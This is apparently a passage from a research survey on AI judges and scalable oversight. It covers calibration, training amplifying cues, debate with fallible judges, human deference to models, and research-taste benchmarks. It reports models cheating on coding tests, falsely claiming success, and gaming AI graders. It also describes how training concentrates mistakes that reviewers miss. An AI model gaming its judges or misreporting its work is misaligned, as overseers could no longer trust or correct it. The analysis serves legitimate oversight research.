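A more direct check is to label some of the new model's answers and see whether the corrected scores match the labels on average. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) did this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-5's ratings in place of human labels. A calibration from one system worked for three others but failed for a system they had instructed to be unhelpful, whose scores came out 0.31 too high. For the verbose model in the first example, about 100 labels would be enough to detect the 17-point error four times in five. Detecting a 5-point error as reliably would take more than 1,000 labels, so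 passing the check with a small sample doesn't rule out an error of that size.

If diagnosis has identified the cue, separate calibration for each model may be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting the score for each group, and then combining the results. This works if length explains why the error rates differ between models and the labelled set contains enough good and bad answers of each length. It won't help if the verbose model's mistakes are also subtler.

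### The limit on label savings

With separate calibration, every model needs its own labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how many of them a judge can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels for one model's answers. However many verdicts the judge gives, no method that is correct on average can make the labels worth more than

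1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest possible variance.

In the theorem, Dorner and colleagues then consider a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, meaning that its verdicts match the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are good. A judge that approved every answer would be right whenever the answer was good, so a judge that meets this condition is no more accurate than one that approves everything. They show that ρ² is then at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

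The saving in labels is often smaller. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge has a q₁ and q₀ of .9, 100 labels used with the judge are as useful as about 164 without it. The saving can be modest even when the judge is more accurate than the model. In the plain model example, the judge grades 86% of the answers correctly and the model gets only 60% right, but 100 labels are still only as useful as about 200 without the judge.

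The proof assumes that labels and verdicts are yes-or-no and that people label a random sample. It makes no assumption about how the judge's errors on one model relate to its errors on another. Reusing a calibration can avoid the limit, but only by making the assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. The limit is higher when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a version of the theorem allows a factor of four.

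With yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, the factor always stayed below two. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They note that the gains in earlier studies rarely exceeded 50%.

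Another way to save labels is to use the judge only to choose which answers people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score, had people label the same share of each group, and combined the human averages. The judge's scores don't enter the final estimate, so a distorted judge can make it less precise but can't bias it. On human preferences, random sampling without these groups had a mean squared error 1.07 to 1.62 times as high. Since people labelled a quarter of the answers in each set, random sampling would have needed about 5% to 40% more labels to match the grouped result. The gains were larger when the task was to check whether a source supports an answer. Adding a PPI-style correction afterwards could have reduced the error by at most about 5%.

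Liu and colleagues also tried giving fewer labels to groups where the judge's scores indicated certainty. This often helped, but for one question-answering system it raised the squared error by 72%. The judge rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly supported, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, but people found only 77% of those answers supported.

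## What the diagnosis changes when the judge oversees a stronger system

When a judge only measures a system, its errors affect only the measurement, but when its verdicts train the system or decide which of many answers to keep, the errors also affect what the system produces. The problem is worst when the system is more capable than the judge, because the judge may not detect what has changed. Methods that would let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable system are called scalable oversight.

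### How selection and training treat each kind of error

Suppose a judge's score has three parts:

score = Q + bC + N

Q is the quality of the answer, C is the amount of some cue, such as citations, b is how strongly the judge rewards the cue, and N is random error. Averaging over k calls divides the variance of N by k but does not change bC.

Now let a developer keep the highest-scoring of 100 answers. If Q, bC and N vary independently, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer exceeds the average answer by these amounts:

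| Scoring method | Quality | Cue | Luck | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per answer | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 4.34 |
| Many calls, averaged | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 3.55 |
| Many calls, and the judge ignores the cue | 2.51 | 0 | 0 | 2.51 |

Averaging gives the developer a better answer, but also one with more of the cue, because random error no longer affects which answer is selected. The first row has the highest total score and the lowest quality.

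In a single round of selection, the cue and the random error do equal damage here. Training treats them differently, because random error belongs to the judge's call and a system can't learn to write answers that get lucky. It can learn to add citations. Let β again be how strongly the training holds the system to its old behaviour. In the same bell-curve model, training changes the system's average answer by

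change in quality = variance of Q / β

change in the cue = b × variance of C / β

Random error drops out of both formulas. Weaker restraint (a lower β) gives more quality and more of the cue. In practice, quality often has a ceiling, since a correct sum can't become more correct, but there is nearly always room for another citation. Once quality reaches that ceiling, further training mostly adds citations. The second formula also implies that a system which never cites anything has no citations for training to reinforce, so a cue can be harmless until the system first produces it. Removing the cue from the score doesn't always end the problem, because training may start to favor another feature, as seemed to happen when a length penalty made answers more confident.

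Users of current models report this sort of behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, and it doesn't show whether the model supplies cues or exploits gaps in what graders can check.

### Mistakes that the judge cannot detect

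The formula for the score assumes that the judge sees Q, but it only has an estimate. Let M be the undeserved credit that an answer gets for mistakes the judge misses:

score = Q + M + bC + N

Training can exploit any error that the judge repeats, whether it is a distortion or a capability failure. If the judge misses the same mistakes every time, M is as repeatable as a response to citations, and training can increase M in the same way. A judge that reads the digits after a decimal point as whole numbers will teach a system to say that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. A judge that can't open a file will reward confident claims about what is in it.

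Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this argument about AI agents that do research on AI safety. They expect training on human approval to concentrate the agents' remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents don't need to intend any deception for this to happen. A simple filter is enough, as an invented example shows. The judge approves every right answer, catches 90% of obvious mistakes and catches 10% of subtle ones:

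| | Before the filter | Approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 800 |
| Obvious mistakes | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle mistakes | 100 | 90 |

The filter cuts the share of wrong answers from 20% to 11%, but subtle mistakes now make up nine tenths of the errors instead of half. If a developer trains a new system on the approved answers, and it makes subtle mistakes in the same proportion, the judge will catch only 18% of its mistakes, compared with 50% before, even though the judge hasn't changed.

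This also makes the score correction described earlier inaccurate. The judge approves 98% of the new system's answers. Using the error rates measured on the old system, the formula estimates that 96% of the answers are right, but the true figure is 89%. A tester therefore has to remeasure a judge's error rates after each substantial round of training against it.

A stronger system can exploit both a judge's distortions and its capability failures, but the diagnosis still matters because the two are detected differently. If the judge is known to favor citations or length, someone who can't assess the answers can still measure these during training and see them increase. Such measurements don't reveal mistakes that the judge misses, which can be found only with a better-informed judge, a source to check against, or a real-world outcome. Even if training removes every distortion, the judge will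 still reward mistakes it can't detect.

It is hard to say how often this already happens. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce work that only looks finished, but they don't measure how much of it escapes notice, because the testers caught every case they counted. The argument about undetected errors rests mainly on reasoning about training.

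AI agents also make mistakes unlike those of people. An agent might save an evaluation under the file name "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could see that it is being tested for scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer may not think to check for it.

### Errors that several studies share

Even when each study is sound, a reviewer can combine the results wrongly. Suppose ten studies each look for scheming in a new model and find none, and each would miss it 30% of the time. A reviewer who assumes the misses are independent would calculate that all ten studies would miss a scheming model about 6 times in a million. If the reviewer started out at 50%, they would then be almost certain that the model is safe.

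Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption, which would make them all miss a scheming model. The chance that all ten miss one is then about 10%, and the same person should still put the probability of scheming at about 9%. An eleventh study with the same assumption would barely change that estimate.

AI agents probably make this problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents share weights, training data and training processes, and that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. If the judges that review the research have the same biases, their approval is little evidence that the research is sound. A distortion in a widely used reward model is therefore more dangerous than an equally large one that affects a single study.

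### Debate before a judge who is sometimes wrong

Debate is one of the main proposals for scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a weaker judge, often a person, settles only the small points that decide the argument. Checking these points should be easier than checking the whole argument. But the method relies on the judge's answers, and the judge will repeat some errors no matter how often someone asks the same question.

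In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a way to tolerate some of those. The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob gets an additional power:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions.
2. If the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.
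3. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.

Bob thus represents the worst set of errors the assumption allows. If Alice wins anyway, her argument can't have depended on the judge being right about any particular small set of questions. Irving shows that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement holds whichever ε-fraction of the judge's answers is wrong.

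Suppose Bob may overwrite 10 answers. An argument that depends on one question always fails because Bob overwrites that answer, but an argument based on 50 questions survives if any 40 of them are enough. The extra rule therefore favours conclusions with many separate supports and rejects some true statements that have only one.

A rule covering every possible question is too large to write down. Irving suggests instead using a frozen copy of Bob, made before the debate begins. The copy marks each question whose answer it would overwrite, and resets after each one so that it can't adapt. Checking a random sample of questions shows whether it marks too many. The copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, which Irving concedes could be very hard. It is also less clear what the rule achieves when the debaters have limited computing power.

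### Which questions ε counts

A fraction of questions has no meaning until someone says how often each question occurs. Suppose people ordinarily meet a million different questions, all equally often, but debates between strong AI systems end up on 1,000 strange ones. If ε is 1% of the ordinary questions, Bob may overwrite 10,000 answers, including all 1,000 that the debates use. The judge could therefore be wrong about every question the debates reach and still satisfy the assumption, and Alice could never establish anything.

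The alternative is to count only the questions that debates put to the judge. If these come up equally often, Bob may overwrite 10 of the 1,000, and Alice has a real chance. But the assumption is now much stronger, because it requires the judge to be right about 990 strange questions, and a good record on ordinary ones is little reason to believe that. Researchers can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask, whereas they may not know how often people ordinarily meet each question.

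A critic of the proposal used computer programs to illustrate the difficulty. In the example, the debate is about whether one particular program ever stops, and the judge can correctly answer that question about any program. If Bob chooses the rule after hearing the topic, he can overwrite every answer that bears on this program, because those answers concern only a tiny fraction of all programs.

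The distinction between capability failures and distortions seems important here, although Irving's assumption treats all errors alike. A judge who doesn't understand lease accounting will err on questions about leases, which may be few, whereas a judge who trusts confident answers can err on almost any question if a debater answers it confidently. Debaters who discover this have every reason to sound confident throughout. The judge's error rate on the questions in a debate could then be far above the rate on ordinary questions, while Bob's allowance stays the same. It is probably best to remove known distortions by other means first and reserve ε for errors that nobody can locate. Irving likewise hopes that other methods can handle errors whose location is known.

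Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, objected that experiments can't establish ε because, for many of the questions people would want to ask, there are no true answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that greater resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. Comparing the judge's answers with the team's then gives some information about ε if the distribution of questions is known. Otherwise, he said, one could raise ε until the debates stop making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly, an option he called "not amazing".

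The first reply is better, but it fails for errors that the team shares with the judge. The second determines how much error the method can practically guard against, not how much the judge makes, which may be more. So Dai's objection still holds for the questions where oversight is most needed, those on which no available team is reliable.

Bowkis and colleagues raise another problem, which would remain even if ε were small. Debate normally breaks a claim into the steps of a deduction, so finding one wrong step is enough to decide the debate. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings, such as the ten studies above, whose errors may be correlated. Even a judge who weighed each finding correctly would need a method for combining them, and existing forms of debate don't provide one.

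### People who check a stronger system

Experiments with people show how deference can look like oversight. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2022 study in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. The original researchers credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. But on a test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter (the person took 4.5 turns on average, against 5.6 in the rest), and accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all.

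Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the others, which gives 55%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they reach

40% + 60% × 70% = 82%

This beats either one alone, but the person hasn't caught any mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. If the questions get harder and the person knows the answers to only 5%, the pair reaches 71.5%, barely above the model alone. The strategy therefore adds little when the person can't answer most of the questions, which is when oversight is needed.

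The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, because hard questions may lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. In a second task, a time limit kept people from reading a long story in full, so few could have known the answers themselves. Conversation length was unrelated to accuracy in that task, which fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

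In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, so their involvement made the answers worse. Others also saw the model's arguments for both options, a very short form of debate, and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer the model gave.

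The main experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They stated their confidence, saw GPT-4's answer, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, again close to what people would get by always accepting the model's answer, which here was 75%.

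After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. GPT-4's suggestions may have contributed to this. On the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

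Recchia and colleagues describe the growing confidence as confirmation bias, a tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but inability could produce some of it too. Suppose a person's research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never contradicts a right one. Someone who starts with 75% confidence and finds no contradiction should move to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 81%

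This reasoning is correct, and it raises confidence in the wrong answers that the research fails to expose. To separate the causes, an experimenter could have some people do the same research without first seeing the AI's answer. If they found the errors more often, seeing the answer first had biased the search. If they did no better, the questions were too hard for them to check.

AISI's research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, lists related questions. One is whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve the training signal. In this experiment, some of that weight would have gone to wrong answers that research had made people more confident in. Another is whether non-experts can judge an AI system's reliability from the kinds of signals people use with human experts, such as tone, confidence and crispness. Like citations, these signals may lose their value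 once a system has trained against them.

### Research proposals and disputed labels

The experts in those experiments knew the correct answers to the questions. On many tasks that people would like to delegate to AI, experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to motivating questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals, made from 50 proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

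Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. For a judge that tosses a coin, 95% of results on 92 pairs fall within

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 / 92) ≈ 40% to 60%

The true range is wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A score of 41% is therefore compatible with guessing, and 60% is only weak evidence of skill. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason, so some of its errors may have come from too little reasoning.

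Errors in the labels also affect the score. Let L be the probability that a label is right and a the probability that the judge is right. If their errors are independent,

agreement − ½ = 2 (L − ½)(a − ½)

If two equally accurate researchers agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would score 87%, and a judge that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. These estimates are rough because they assume that one proposal in each pair is truly better and that the researchers make their mistakes independently.

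The formula also shows that if a score is reliably below 50%, either the judge or the labels must be wrong more often than right. A judge that knows nothing has an a of one half and scores 50%, however bad the labels are. Random mistakes in the labels move every score towards 50% but not past it. If the judge is wrong more often than right, it can tell the proposals apart in some way but consistently prefers the worse ones. That is closer to a distortion, or to a mistaken method, than to a lack of information.

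Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when Baig and colleagues gave it a scoring guide and no examples, but 35% when they gave it examples of researchers' preferences and no guide. They read the models' explanations and found a pattern that may help explain the drop. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, and such a rule can be consistently wrong on new proposals. But 35% was the lowest of 20 results, from five models with four prompts each, so chance may partly explain the low score.

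The other result concerns Fable 5, the most accurate model in the main test. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different motivating questions. Since it averaged 60% overall, it must have been right on only about 23% of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The scoring guide, which the models also saw, told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven 42% of their choices on these 18 pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points across models.

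The deletion is stronger evidence than the explanations, and it suggests a distortion. But whether to call it a distortion depends on the scoring guide. Someone who had asked the question might well want the proposal that answers it, and would see less wrong with the models' choices.

Disagreements like these limit how much any score on such a test can reveal. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. Some of the causes resemble the failures of AI judges. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. More knowledge could eventually settle the differences in expectations, but not those about what should count. A reader of the LessWrong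 version of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and no web search, so both may have judged less well than they could.

One way to avoid relying on disputed preferences is to measure outcomes. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended research problems, had a separate AI agent write the code, and scored the models on how well the research turned out. On average across the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than each task's best human expert, reaching the same results with less than half the computing power (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This shows that weak agreement with experts is poor evidence of weak research ability in general. It is consistent with the low scores on TASTE, which tested earlier models on a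 different skill, judging proposals that nobody had carried out.

### Tests that work without an answer key

Much of the diagnosis described so far depends on knowing which answer is better. Without knowing this, a tester can still measure how unstable a judge is and what influences its verdicts, but usually can't measure how often it is right.

| Test | Without an answer key |
|---|---|
| Repeated calls | Still measure random error |
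| Identical answers and swapped orders | Still reveal preferences that content can't justify |
| Counterfactual pairs | Still show how far a cue moves verdicts, if the edit leaves quality unchanged |
| Deliberate damage to an answer | Still shows whether the judge notices that kind of flaw, if the damage certainly makes the answer worse |
| Supplying a source or fact | Shows whether the verdict changes, but not whether it improves |
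| Flip rate, d′ and c | Unavailable, because they require correct labels |
| Matched wrong answers for self-preference | Unavailable, because the tester must know which answers are wrong |
| Correcting scores with the judge's error rates | Unavailable, because the error rates come from labelled answers |

Baig and colleagues could have found one weakness of their judges without labels from researchers. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate, even after averaging over both orders. Sensitivity to order may therefore be a useful warning sign when labels are missing, but it can't replace them, because a judge whose answers don't depend on order can still be biased.

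The same applies to whole oversight methods. AISI's agenda calls for experiments on whether small changes to the input produce very different results when people run these methods. A method whose results change this much is unreliable, whichever answer is correct.

To test a judge's competence, testers need a substitute for the answer key. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can check but the judge can't, and research problems that were solved after a model's training data ended. Both supply reliable answers while keeping the task hard for the judge. Testers can also use problems that already have objective measures. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did this when they tested automated research on failures such as deception. They chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid relying on fallible human judgment. This approach leaves out problems that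 have no such measure.

Bowkis and colleagues' third suggestion is to have one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can measure the share that are caught even when nobody knows whether the papers are otherwise correct. This catch rate applies only to the errors that someone thought to plant. Training against a judge favours the errors it misses, so the first team should plant errors made by agents that were rewarded for getting past that same judge, and should replace these errors as the system under oversight improves.
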